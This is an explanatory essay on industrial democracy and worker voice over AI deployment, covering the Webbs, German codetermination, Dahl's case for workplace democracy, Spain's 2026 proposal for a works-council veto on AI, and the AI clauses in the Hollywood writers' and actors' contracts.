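# Industrial democracy and worker voice over AI deployment

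## What is industrial democracy, and what has codetermination changed?

Industrial democracy is the participation of workers, directly or through representatives, in decisions that govern their work or their firm. Since the 1890s, people have used the term for arrangements that give workers very different amounts of power. To see the range, suppose a call-centre company plans to install an AI system that routes each call to a worker, times the conversation and scores it. Supervisors would use the scores to set shifts and bonuses.

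At a minimum, the company informs its staff what the system measures and when it starts. Under consultation, the company must also hear their views before deciding, but the decision remains its own. In collective bargaining, a union and the company negotiate over, say, how far a score may affect pay, and reach an agreement that binds both. The union's gains depend largely on how much a strike would cost each side. Under co-decision, the company may not switch the system on until the workers' representatives consent or an arbiter settles the dispute. In a self-governing enterprise, which the political theorist Robert Dahl defended in 1985, the workers elect the people who decide whether to buy the system at all.

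A loose definition hides the differences between these. Royden Harrison's New Left Review essay, *Retreat from Industrial Democracy*, quoted one that covered any scheme based on a genuine concern for workers' right to share in the control of industrial decisions. By that test, an employer who merely bargains with a union qualifies. Harrison granted that bargaining gave workers a share in decisions about wages, hours and conditions, but said they still had no effective part in deciding what to produce, when, where and how. In the call centre, the union might have a say in the bonus but none in the purchase.

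### The Webbs' line between process and conditions

The social researchers and socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb offered a theory of that boundary in *Industrial Democracy* (1897). They spent six years examining the constitutions and methods of practically every trade union in the United Kingdom, and asked which industrial decisions workers ought to control. They used the phrase "industrial democracy" in two senses.

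The Webbs used "industrial democracy" in two senses. The first referred to the unions themselves, which they saw as thousands of voluntary working-class democracies whose members kept rewriting the rules as conditions changed. Some unions had put every question to a direct vote, with an unemployed member carrying a ballot box round the pits and factories. By the 1890s they were handing complicated questions to elected representatives and salaried officials, which the Webbs approved of. The second sense concerned the workplace. The Webbs wrote that the men who made the American and French revolutions had attacked personal power in the castle, the altar and the throne but left it unchecked in the farm, the factory and the mine. The Webbs saw the campaigns for factory laws and the right to form unions as a demand for a constitution in industry.

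Unions enforced their rules by three methods: mutual insurance, collective bargaining and legal enactment. Under mutual insurance, members paid into a common fund that supported them in sickness, old age or unemployment. It also helped in wage disputes, because a member with a union pension had less need to undercut the union's rate. Collective bargaining could produce rules that bound a trade almost as a law would. In 1893 the boilermakers' union and the shipbuilding employers agreed to limit apprentices to two for every seven journeymen and to fix their term at five years, though employers still chose the recruits. Nine-tenths of the employers signed, after which a boy could hardly enter the trade in Great Britain on any other terms. Legal enactment meant persuading Parliament to write the rule into law.

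Miners earned by the ton, but the hewer at the bottom of the pit could not see the owner's man weigh his coal at the top. In 1860, the Webbs recount, the miners won the right through Parliament to appoint their own checker at the scales. The owners resisted, and secured a condition that he must already work at that colliery. Later laws strengthened the right. By 1897 a simple majority in any pit could elect a checker, every pieceworker there contributed to his wages (including those who had voted against having one), and the courts required the owner to give him free access to the weighing machines. Textile workers obtained a different safeguard in the 1890s. Their employers had to state in writing, before a job began, every particular needed to calculate the pay, and a government officer checked the statements. Neither law gave workers a say over what to mine or weave, but both let them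 verify a measurement on which their income depended, which a call-centre worker cannot do if she has never seen the formula for her score.

Reviewing the Webbs' book in January 1898, The Spectator read it as advising unions to abandon insurance, bargain without severely disrupting business, and rely far more on the law. The reviewer recognized that unions would lose much of their old freedom of action by doing so. But the Webbs wanted unions to keep paying unemployment benefit, and they did not assume, as the reviewer thought, that the existing industrial system would last. They expected salaried officers of co-operatives, towns and the state to replace private employers, and held that workers would need unions just as much under these officers, because public managers would also want to produce cheaply.

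In their chapter on machinery, the Webbs distinguished a worker's claim to an occupation from his claim to decent terms. They thought a democratic public would not tolerate resistance to inventions, though it might follow John Stuart Mill's suggestion and make some provision for the people a machine displaced. Unions could still insist on the terms under which machines were used. The Webbs quoted George Barnes, general secretary of the engineers' union, who argued in 1897 that machinery raised output enough to reward both employer and buyer without cutting the wage of the worker who tended it. Barnes was willing to let an impartial public authority with technical advisers decide the question.

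A union that refused to bargain over a new process could lose the work altogether. The ironfounders would not negotiate piece rates for machine casting, and the Webbs reported that the work went to a separate class of men whom the union did not admit. Cotton spinners and weavers responded to the constant speeding up of their machines by writing increasingly elaborate price lists. The Webbs also expected each union to ask for too little, because it would fear that more expensive labour would encourage inventions to replace it.

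The Webbs therefore divided industrial decisions among different groups. They argued that consumers should decide what to produce, whether private firms or public bodies serve them, because workers know no more about demand than other citizens do, and people trained for one service have an interest in keeping demand as it is. Directors of industry should choose the materials, processes and staff, because their training and self-interest both lead them towards the best and cheapest production. The Webbs thought unions especially unfit to make these choices, because their members do not know the alternatives and favour the process they already work with.

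An employer can cut costs with a better machine or a lower wage, and in the short run both look equally good to him. The Webbs therefore wanted someone else to guard the conditions of employment. Consumers cannot know the conditions behind everything they buy. The employer knows the hours and wages but has never worked those hours or lived on those wages, and competitors undersell him if he is generous. In the Webbs' scheme, the union states the terms on which its members will work, and consumers decide through their purchases how many workers are hired on those terms. The elected government may overrule any party in the public interest.

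The Webbs knew that this line is less firm than it looks. They conceded that the choice of a process, or even of a foreman, may worsen workers' standard of life, and that such indirect effects pass "imperceptibly" into the setting of wages and hours. They therefore required managers to take the objections of workers' representatives into account. In the terms used above, they allowed workers consultation over the process and bargaining over the conditions.

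An AI system that assigns and scores work falls on both sides of that line. It is a process, so by the Webbs' reasoning the choice to use it belongs to management. But its scores also set the pace of work, the shifts and part of the pay, which are conditions of employment. Negotiating those conditions afterwards only partly solves the problem, because whoever designed the scoring has already decided what counts as a good call.

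The Webbs rejected the option of workers running firms themselves. In a footnote, they wrote that large-scale industry had made self-governing associations of manual workers impossible, and that "co-partnership" schemes were incompatible with the common rules a union has to maintain across a whole trade. A worker who shares in one firm's profits has a reason to undercut other firms. The Webbs noted that consumers' co-operatives had prospered instead, holding 95% of the British co-operative movement's capital and accounting for 75% of its production. These figures show that worker-run firms were rare in the 1890s, but a shortage of capital would explain that as well as a defect in self-government would.

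### How German codetermination works

Codetermination, workers' legal right to share in decisions, doesn't fit neatly into any of the Webbs' three methods. Parliament creates the right, as in legal enactment, but the law gives workers a say in decisions instead of setting their hours or wages. Germany built the most developed version in stages. The new republic passed the Works Councils Act in 1920, after a revolutionary movement had demanded much more. Under the act, employees in workplaces with at least twenty staff elected councils. The Nazi government abolished them. After the war the coal and steel unions threatened to strike, and in 1951 they won half the seats on the supervisory boards of the larger companies in their industries. A law of 1952 set common rules for works councils across the private sector and gave workers a third of the board seats in many other companies. Legislators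 widened the councils' powers in 1972, and in 1976 they gave workers half the board seats in large companies generally.

The works council operates at the level of the workplace. Staff may, but need not, elect one where there are at least five permanent employees. Union members and non-members vote alike. The council may not call a strike, and pay scales are mostly a matter for unions and employers' associations. Its powers vary by subject. The employer needs its consent on the scheduling of hours, the principles of pay and the use of technical devices that monitor staff, a category that includes much workplace AI. If the two cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The employer must also hear the council before any dismissal. When a company with more than twenty employees plans to close a plant or introduce fundamentally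 new working methods, it must negotiate with the council, but the council cannot stop the change and can enforce only compensation for the people affected.

The councils' rights are therefore strong on working conditions and weaker the closer a matter is to running the business, which is roughly the division the Webbs drew. Board seats go further, giving workers a say in how the business is run. A German corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers and approves certain major decisions. The workers' share of supervisory board seats depends on the company's size and industry.

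| Company | Workers' share of supervisory board seats | Who prevails if the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 and up to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders, by majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | One half | The chair, whom the shareholder side can choose |
| Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | One half | A neutral additional member |

In the middle row, workers and shareholders have equal numbers of seats but not equal power. Under the 1976 Act, the board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority. If no candidate reaches it, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone and the workers' representatives choose the deputy. If a vote ties, the board votes again, and if the second vote also ties, the chair casts an extra vote. One of the workers' seats also goes to a senior manager. If the call-centre company brought its AI system before such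 a board, the shareholders' representatives could approve it even if every worker representative voted against it. Employers nonetheless challenged the Act as an attack on property, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 1979, partly because shareholders kept the final say.

### What the seats changed

Economists had a more specific fear than the employers' lawyers, which they call the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for a plant, it cannot easily recover the money, and workers with power on the board could then press for a larger share of the returns. Investors who foresee this would invest less. On this reasoning, codetermination should raise wages for a while and leave firms short of capital.

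Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested the prediction in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a German reform of August 1994. Until then, most German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, even if they had fewer than 500 employees. The reform exempted stock corporations founded after that date as long as they stayed below 500 employees, while older ones remained bound by the requirement. Two firms founded a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards. The economists compared firms founded before and after the reform. This is more informative than comparing all firms with and without worker directors, because the law ties the seats to size and legal form, and large firms differ from small ones in many other ways. They also checked the result against limited liability companies, to which the reform did not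 apply, in case firms founded before and after August 1994 differed for some other reason.

Contrary to the hold-up prediction, firms with worker directors had more capital, and more capital per worker, than firms without them. They outsourced less and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. They did not pay higher wage premiums or share more of their profits with staff, and capital's share of income rose. The three economists found no clear effect on profitability or the cost of borrowing. They suggested that board seats let workers bargain over investment itself, or that regular contact between the two sides builds enough trust for long-term spending, and their data fit either explanation.

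The finding is strong for the firms it covers, small and medium-sized stock corporations where workers hold a minority of seats. It is less certain for the near-parity boards of the largest companies, where the older evidence is mixed. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid, in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), found that companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31 percent discount to those where workers held a third. But companies move from one group to the other by growing past 2,000 employees, so the effect of the seats is hard to separate from the effect of size. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider, in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018), found that parity boards protected skilled workers from layoffs when their industry suffered a shock, and that those workers earned about 3.3 percent less in return. Unskilled manual workers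 got no such protection, which suggests that worker representatives on a board may represent some workers better than others.

Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022). They concluded that the effects on firms and workers were zero or small and positive, though moderate gains in productivity, wages and job security remained possible. They also compared countries before and after codetermination reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s, and found no effect on aggregate economic performance or the quality of industrial relations.

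A result near zero can mean either that sharing power does little harm or that the law gives workers little power. The review's explanations tend to support the second reading. Codetermination laws mostly give workers a minority of board seats, or equal representation that shareholders can override. Countries that adopt these laws tend to have a good deal of informal worker voice already, so the law adds less than it would elsewhere. Unions and collective agreements may also already do much of what worker directors could. There is therefore good evidence against the claim that worker directors ruin companies, but almost none on what a board would do if workers could outvote the owners.

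Low coverage also limits the effects of codetermination. In 2021, only about 8 percent of German private-sector workplaces with five or more employees had a works council, according to the establishment survey of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the country's employment agency. Large workplaces are far more likely to have one, so the councils still represented about two-fifths of employees in western Germany and about a third in the east.

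Board seats for workers are compulsory above the thresholds, but companies have ways to avoid them. A company that converts into a European Company, a legal form under EU law, can generally keep the board arrangement it had at the time, so one that converts before reaching 2,000 employees may grow well past that number without giving workers half the seats. Others use a foreign legal form or a foundation, or keep staff in subsidiaries that do not count towards the parent's total under the one-third rule. Some do not comply. In a 2020 report for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is linked to the German trade unions, Sebastian Sick counted about 300 companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany and no parity board. Together they employed over two million people. The owners of those companies evidently expect worker directors to cost them money or limit their freedom of action, although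 economists have so far had trouble finding such effects.

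## Do workers have a right to govern the firms they work for?

If workers had a right to vote on how their firms are governed, it would matter less whether worker directors cost a company money. Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that they have this right. For decades he had favoured workplace democracy because he thought it would work better than the alternatives. In the late 1970s he began to argue that justice requires it, which would make it wrong for a majority of citizens to withhold it even if they doubted its benefits.

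### Dahl's argument

Dahl started from associations of any kind and asked when their members have a right to govern them on equal terms. He gave seven conditions, which Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, set out before attacking the argument:

1. The association makes decisions that bind all its members.
2. Some deliberation comes before the adoption of a rule.
3. Only people who are subject to the decisions ought to make them.
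4. The good of each member deserves equal consideration.
5. Each adult member is entitled to be the final judge of his or her own interests.
6. The adult members are roughly equally well qualified to decide which matters need a binding collective decision.
7. If several people have equally good claims to something scarce and valuable, and it divides into equal shares, each should get an equal share.

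Power over the rules is scarce and valuable, and votes divide it into equal shares. If nobody in the association has a better claim to that power than anyone else, each member should have one vote. Dahl called this right inalienable, meaning that members keep it whether or not they use it.

Dahl assumed that a state meets the conditions. For a firm, he thought critics could seriously dispute only whether its decisions are binding and whether its members are competent. In the call centre, managers decide how the AI system routes and scores calls, and an agent who ignores them can lose her job. Dahl considered dismissal severe enough to make a decision binding, even without police to enforce it. He concluded that if democracy is justified in the state, it must also be justified in the firm. In an essay for Dissent, *Democracy in the Workplace*, he called this a stronger justification than the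 usual claim that voting at work makes people better citizens.

The conclusion follows only for people who support democracy for Dahl's reason. Someone who values elections only because they remove bad governments without bloodshed can consistently favour them in the state but not in the firm, since competition and bankruptcy already remove some bad managers.

In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), Dahl restated another argument, about the effect of corporate ownership on politics outside the firm. Corporate capitalism distributes wealth, income, status and access to information very unequally, and people with more of these have more influence over government. The state can redistribute, but only through constant effort that is not always politically possible, and even then it changes the distribution of wealth much less than that of income. Dahl expected workers who set their own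 pay scales to share the surplus and to choose much narrower scales than the ratios of ten or twenty to one that he saw in American firms. He admitted that inequality between firms would remain, because some have richer markets or more capital per worker, so the state might still need to tax and to limit money in politics. This argument for worker control depends on its predicted effects, so it would give no reason to change who runs firms if strict limits on political spending achieved the same equality.

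Dahl's remedy for both problems was the self-governing enterprise, in which everyone who works in the firm has exactly one vote. The members, directly or through representatives, set wages and decide how much of the surplus to reinvest and how much to distribute. He expected the members of all but the smallest firms to elect a board, which would appoint and remove the executives. He preferred cooperative ownership, in which the firm's assets belong to the workers as a body. No member can sell a piece of the firm, just as a citizen cannot sell a piece of the country, but each has an internal account that receives a share of the surplus.

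### Property, contracts and the freedom to quit

Shareholders would reply that the company is theirs. Dahl accepted that people have a moral right to economic liberty but denied that this gives them a right to control a corporation. He regarded ownership as a legal convention that citizens may redefine and that must give way when it conflicts with a moral right. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson disagreed. He held that private property is itself a moral right and outranks any claim to a vote at work.

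Mayer thought both of them had misdescribed the conflict. Following the philosopher Christopher McMahon, he argued that ownership is a right to exclude other people from a thing. The owner of the call centre's headsets and software may forbid anyone to use them, but owning them gives him no power to make anyone answer the phone. That power comes from the employment contract, in which the agent gives up her say in return for a wage. In Dahl's economy, owners could keep their assets and lease them to worker-run firms, so the law would mainly take away workers' freedom to sell their voice. David Ellerman, reviewing *A Preface to Economic Democracy*, also focused on the contract, but he compared it to the pact of subjection from which older liberal theorists derived undemocratic government.

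Owners would still have some power under leasing. Mayer cites the economist John Roemer, who showed that if workers have no property of their own, lenders can extract through interest what employers used to extract through profit.

If the employer's power rests on a contract, it matters how freely the worker signed it and how easily she can leave. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1993 that a worker who stays when she has other reasonable jobs to go to has accepted her lack of a vote. Dahl had anticipated this objection in his book, writing that leaving a job is often so hard that membership of a firm is little more voluntary than citizenship of a town. Mayer granted Dahl the point and added that Arneson's test would disenfranchise most residents of American towns, who can often move house more easily than they can change jobs.

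Mayer therefore looked at how people come under an authority's rules. A state imposes its laws on everyone in its territory without asking them, whereas a firm has authority only over people who take a job there. His main example is a monastery. A novice joins knowing he will have no vote, and few people think the monastery wrongs him, even though he may find it harder to leave than an employee would. By contrast, Mayer held that a union owes its members a vote if it can require every employee to join, because it conscripts them.

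Poor workers are a difficulty for this view, because someone who must take any job on offer hardly chooses her employer. Mayer proposed improving her choices through a generous welfare state or a redistribution of property. He also allowed that society might set a minimum of worker voice that no contract can remove, possibly through compulsory unionization or codetermination. But he compared guaranteeing workers an equal vote to guaranteeing that every worker will earn as much as the chief executive.

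*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) discusses six objections to comparing firms with states, including workers' consent and their freedom to leave. Drawing on that work, González-Ricoy argues in *Little Republics* (2021) that some citizens, like some workers, can leave more easily than others. The actor Gérard Depardieu could leave France after quickly obtaining Russian citizenship in 2013, yet nobody concludes that the French can do without a vote. González-Ricoy also imagines two equally ruthless dictators, one of whom leaves the borders open, which does little to excuse how that dictator treats the people who stay. He thinks free entry and exit can be enough in a single encounter, such as a boxing match, but not in a continuing relationship that affects people's basic interests.

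This reply does not dispose of Mayer's example, because the monastery is a continuing relationship too. A better reason to doubt that joining a firm settles the question comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that firms hire employees so that managers can redirect them as circumstances change, without negotiating every task. An agent who joined in 2019 agreed to follow instructions that neither side could foresee, and the AI system that now scores her calls came later. Mayer can answer that she knew she would have no vote on such changes, but consent that general is weak evidence that she accepted this one.

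González-Ricoy's conclusion is more cautious than Dahl's. He argues that, unless there are weightier reasons against it, employers' power should meet standards comparable to those of a legitimate state, including civil liberties, due process and accountability to the people under it. A works council with a veto might meet those standards, and it would also fit within the minimum voice Mayer was willing to consider. The case for some guaranteed say is therefore much stronger than the case for Dahl's equal vote.

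In *A Right to Workplace Democracy?* (2001), Dahl replied to Mayer that his argument was more consequentialist than Mayer had understood, and that it concerned consequences for economic effectiveness and property rights as well as for the democratic process. Mayer complained in *A Rejoinder to Robert Dahl* that Dahl had attributed to him a libertarian position he had explicitly rejected. If the right does depend partly on consequences, it also depends on whether workers can run firms well.

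### Can workers run a firm?

Dahl set a modest standard of competence. Workers must be able to decide which matters to settle themselves and on what terms to delegate the rest, the same standard democracies apply to voters. They need not understand finance or software. He thought employees usually know more about their firm than citizens know about public affairs. He also compared them with shareholders, who now hold the votes but are mostly passive and rely on management for their information. Workers have good reason to care about the firm's future, since an investor can sell shares more easily than a worker can find another job.

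This is a fair answer to the charge of ignorance, but it is less convincing against the Webbs' other complaint, that workers favour the process they already use. Call-centre agents may know better than anyone whether a score reflects how good a call was, yet still be poor judges of whether customers would be better off without a call centre.

Economists also worried that a worker-run firm might hire too few people and stay too small, because each new member reduces everyone else's share of the surplus. Dahl answered with the record of the Mondragon cooperatives in the Basque Country, which invested at nearly four times the average rate for industry in their province between 1971 and 1979. Their bank had helped to launch about a hundred cooperatives in a quarter of a century, and only one had failed. An economist whom Dahl quotes compared this with the 80 to 90 percent of new small American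 businesses that failed within five years.

That comparison is too favorable to Mondragon. A group with an idea for a cooperative spent eighteen months to two years on a feasibility study with an adviser from the bank, which then financed only the promising proposals. Most new American businesses went through no similar process. Mondragon's record still supports Dahl's narrower claim that worker-run firms can succeed if they have trained managers, a source of capital and help with new products. He blamed the lack of such support for the collapse of many British and American cooperatives in the late nineteenth century.

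The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *When Does Worker Ownership Work* that the main obstacle to worker ownership is disagreement among the workers. Nearly all investors want the company to become more valuable, but workers differ in age, skill and pay, so they disagree about layoffs, wages and investment. Reaching decisions takes time and strains goodwill. On this account, worker ownership does best where the members do similar work, as the partners in a law firm do. Citizens disagree even more than employees, and few people treat that as a reason to abolish elections, but a firm can fail because a competitor decides faster, which rarely happens to a state.

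González-Ricoy responds to efficiency arguments in general by saying that many limits on employers' power have no economic cost or even bring a benefit, and that justice sometimes outweighs efficiency. The German findings on codetermination support his claim about economic cost, but only where workers' powers are modest.

### Subject to the firm, or affected by it?

Dahl argued that people who are subject to a firm's decisions should have a vote. Under a rival principle, everyone the decisions affect would have one. To compare the two, suppose that a company with 2,400 employees in Spain and Portugal plans to replace its 600 call-centre agents with an AI system. Another 400 agents work for a contractor in Morocco. They follow the company's scripts, and the company's software scores their calls. The company has two million customers.

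If everyone subject to the company gets a vote, its 2,400 employees can all vote. But the 600 agents could still be outvoted by their 1,800 colleagues, who might well favour a plan that raises their own bonuses. An equal vote therefore gives the agents a share in power but doesn't guarantee them protection. Whether the Moroccan agents get a vote depends on what "subject" means. If it means having an employment contract with the company, they don't, and the company could shrink its electorate by outsourcing more work. If it means having to follow the company's rules, they should vote too.

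Under the rival principle, the customers vote as well, because they will have to deal with the AI system. The employees would then make up about 0.1 percent of the electorate, and a customer who faces a slightly more annoying phone call would have the same vote as an agent who loses her income. It is also unclear where to stop extending the vote, since the plan affects taxpayers who fund unemployment benefits, shops near the call centre and the staff of competing companies.

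Ferreras (2023), in *Democratizing the Corporation*, defends the narrower electorate. She calls workers "labor investors" because they invest time and effort in the firm, as shareholders invest money. She argues that the firm's decisions affect customers and neighbours, but only workers are subject to its rules.

The distinction works best where customers can go elsewhere. Mayer points out that police officers have no right to elect their own chiefs, because all citizens are subject to the police. Similarly, the customers of a region's only water company cannot easily escape its decisions, so Dahl's own conditions begin to support their claim to a say. Dahl answered that a self-governing enterprise, like a town, acts within limits set by markets and by an elected government. Consumer law could, for instance, require every company to let callers reach a human being, and leave the workers to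 decide how to staff the phones.

### Two chambers and the Spanish report

Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, proposes economic bicameralism, a compromise between Dahl's enterprise and the ordinary corporation. She models it on parliaments, where an upper chamber for property owners came to share power with an elected lower one. The people who invest capital and the people who invest labour would each have a chamber, and a decision would need a majority in both. Shareholders would keep a veto, which Dahl would have denied them, and workers would gain one, which they lack on most German boards.

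In February 2025 Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, asked a committee of thirteen academics under Ferreras to work out what Article 129.2 of the Spanish Constitution requires. The article tells public authorities to promote participation in firms and to help workers gain access to ownership. The committee presented *Two Promises to Those Who Work* (2026) in Madrid on 2 February 2026. In June, the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work published a booklet, *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, which explains the main proposals.

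The committee wants works councils to have the right to shape, approve or veto the introduction of AI systems that affect work, including those for hiring, monitoring, evaluation and customer relations. In multinationals the right would belong to the European Works Council, a body of employee delegates that EU law provides for in companies with at least 1,000 employees, including at least 150 in each of two member states. These councils now have only the right to be informed and consulted. Under the proposal, an AI system would need majority approval from both the company's board and the council, and the company would pay for an AI expert to advise the delegates.

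The committee would also give workers a third of the board seats in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. It cites Germany as its precedent for the half share. But German law grants full parity at 1,000 employees only in coal, iron and steel, so the proposal goes well beyond what the law requires of most large German companies. A company could instead give its works council a voting weight equal to the board's. For workers outside the company, such as the Moroccan agents, the committee proposes that lead firms identify everyone who contributes labour along their supply chains, so that they can be represented too.

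Suppose the company in the example has a board of twelve, half of them worker directors, and a European Works Council of thirty. Management proposes to replace all 600 agents. All six shareholder directors and two worker directors vote in favour, so the plan passes the board by 8 to 4. The council rejects it by 16 to 14. Across the two bodies, 22 of 42 people support the plan, but it fails because it has no majority in the council. Management then proposes a revised plan: the AI system will handle only billing questions, and no agent will lose her job for two years. The council approves it by 19 to 11 and the board by 7 to 5, so the company may go ahead.

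The council cannot impose its own plan. Even if all thirty delegates wanted a system that helps agents draft their replies instead, the six shareholder directors could stop it. A dual majority protects whatever is already in place. That helps workers keep out a new system, but once the company has installed one, the same rule could make it hard for them to remove it.

In *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey warned that two chambers with equal power may deadlock. He also asked how anyone would judge managers who no longer answer to shareholders first, since a plan that pleases one chamber may look like failure to the other. A German-style conciliation committee could settle deadlocks, though its neutral chair would hold the deciding vote.

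Business representatives had objected before the committee started writing. HR Policy Global, in its 2025 briefing *Spain*, noted that all the members were academics, expected theory to count for more than business practice, and warned of new restrictions on management decisions. After publication, Ferreras told the Catalan newspaper Ara that opponents felt threatened because the report would break capital's monopoly on decision-making. That is probably true, but it does not address a manager's fear that a rival without a works council will install the same AI system a year earlier.

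The report has no legal force. The board seats would require changes to Spanish company law and the Workers' Statute, the country's basic employment law. Díaz belongs to Sumar, a left-wing alliance that was in government with Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's Socialists when the report came out, as The Nation noted in *Spain's Left Has a New Frontier*. In June the committee was still presenting the veto as a proposal, and suggested that Spain could take the lead by adding it when writing the EU's revised directive on European Works Councils into national law.

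## How much say do workers have over AI at work, and what does it achieve?

Spain's proposed veto would be new law, but some workers already have a say over AI. American screenwriters and actors won theirs through collective bargaining and must defend their terms each time a contract expires. German works councils have rights set by statute, which last until parliament changes them but cover only the subjects parliament chose.

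### The writers' contract of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), two allied unions on the east and west coasts, bargains for film and television writers with an alliance of studios and streaming companies. In September 2023, after a strike of almost five months, the two sides agreed on a contract with a new Article 72 on generative AI. The full wording is in the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2023).

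The studios accepted that AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. They also accepted that text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories that earn writers pay and credit. This is meant to stop studios from counting an AI draft as a script and hiring a writer only to rewrite it, which costs less than hiring one to write a script.

Clause C removes that saving. It applies when a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells her to base her work on it. The studio must disclose that the text came from AI. It may not count the text as assigned material, which would lower her pay, or as source material, which could affect her credit. It also may not use the text to deny her "separated rights", which are rights the author of an original script can keep, such as those over a stage version. Studios also promised not to publish AI text just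 to get around the clause.

Suppose, in round figures, that the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite, with another $10,000 for a writer who starts without assigned material. A studio generates a complete screenplay with AI and hires Ana to rewrite it. If the AI draft counted as a script, she could receive as little as $40,000. Under clause C, she receives at least $110,000, and the AI draft doesn't affect her credit. If the studio then hires Ben to rewrite Ana's version, he gets the $40,000 rewrite fee, and the guild considers her version when it decides who gets credit for writing the film.

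Starting with AI therefore does not reduce Ana's minimum fee, but the studio may save money elsewhere. Article 72 does not forbid studios from generating scripts or require a minimum number of writers, although other parts of the contract require some staffing in television. A studio could generate fifty drafts and hire one writer to work on the best, where it might once have paid several writers to develop ideas.

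Studios also cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though they can require one that produces no text, such as a plagiarism detector. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies, but her script still counts as literary material. The definition of generative AI excludes software for "operational and analytical functions". A studio could therefore presumably use a program to forecast ticket sales and choose scripts based on the forecasts, which may affect a writer's career more than whether AI wrote the first draft.

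The guild's eastern branch describes the disclosure duty more broadly than the contract does. According to WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a company must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. Clause C applies the duty to unpublished material that the writer must use as a basis, so a studio might argue that it need not disclose the origin of some background notes, for example.

The two sides did not settle whether studios may use scripts to train AI. Each reserved its rights, and the guild kept the right to argue that training requires writers' permission. It has since pursued the dispute outside the contract. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, demanding that they stop what it called the theft of writers' work, and in November 2025 it joined a court brief against training on copyrighted work without consent.

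If the guild asks, each studio must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the studio uses and plans to use generative AI. The guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had met with every major studio individually. The meetings give the guild information but no power to stop a plan, and the studios can insist on confidentiality.

### What the 2026 contract changed

The guild and the studios reached their next deal in April 2026, before the old contract expired. Some press accounts described its AI terms as largely a repeat of the 2023 terms, while others suggested that the guild had won restrictions on training. Ulaby (2026) reported for NPR that the contract was expected to contain new rules on matters such as licensing for AI training.

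According to the summary from WGA (2026), the contract keeps all the 2023 protections and also requires companies to notify the guild about certain AI training licences. If the guild asks, the company must discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. But the company does not have to pay them, and the guild cannot block the deal.

Even the duty to notify is narrow. In the full text (WGA, 2026), it covers only paid licences to an unaffiliated business to train a commercially available AI system that the public can use and that creates new outputs. A studio must tell the guild if it sells a chatbot company access to 500 scripts, but not if it trains a private model on the same scripts for its own staff. Amazon owns a studio and develops AI models, so a licence from its studio to its AI business would presumably be exempt too.

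The guild had other priorities, including its health fund, which was under strain. The companies agreed to contribute an extra $280 million over the contract. In exchange, the guild accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three, according to WGAE's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026). Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The trade was reasonable for people who need health insurance, but it fixed the AI terms until May 2030, and AI will probably change before then.

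### The actors' test for synthetic performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated a different kind of limit in 2026. Its contract distinguishes a digital replica, which copies a particular actor, from a "synthetic", an AI-generated figure that passes for a human actor but resembles no identifiable person. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", is the best-known example of a synthetic. Using a replica generally requires getting the actor's consent and paying them, but with a synthetic there is no particular actor to ask or pay.

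Producers stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value compared with a digital replica as well, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). If a producer wants a synthetic for a fall from a burning helicopter because the stunt would be too dangerous, the union can answer that a replica of a paid actor could fall just as safely. The producer must notify the union and bargain before using the synthetic. If the producer breaks these commitments, an arbitrator can award more than a human actor would have earned.

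Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Observers had expected the union to demand a simpler remedy, a payment for each synthetic equal to the fee of the actor it replaced, but studio sources told TheWrap that studios would not accept this (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and hopes the delay and uncertainty will deter producers.

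The writers' clause is more predictable, since a studio can work out in advance what Ana will cost. The actors' test reaches further into decisions usually left to management, because a producer has to justify a casting choice. Much of its effect depends on whether an arbitrator would accept lower cost as "value". The phrase refers to value for the film, which suggests that saving money is not enough, but no ruling has yet settled the point. The actors' agreement, which members ratified with 91.4% in favour according to Screen Daily, also gives their union the same notice of training licences as the writers get.

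### What American employers must bargain over

Few American workers could negotiate contracts like these, because only a minority belong to a union, as TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) points out. Even then, an employer may be able to refuse to discuss the decision union members care about most.

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. On other lawful matters, called permissive subjects, either side may make a proposal, but the other may decline to discuss it, and neither may insist on it as a condition of signing a contract. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in its 1958 Borg-Warner decision. The distinction resembles the Webbs' division between the conditions of work and the running of the business, and the courts have had similar trouble applying it.

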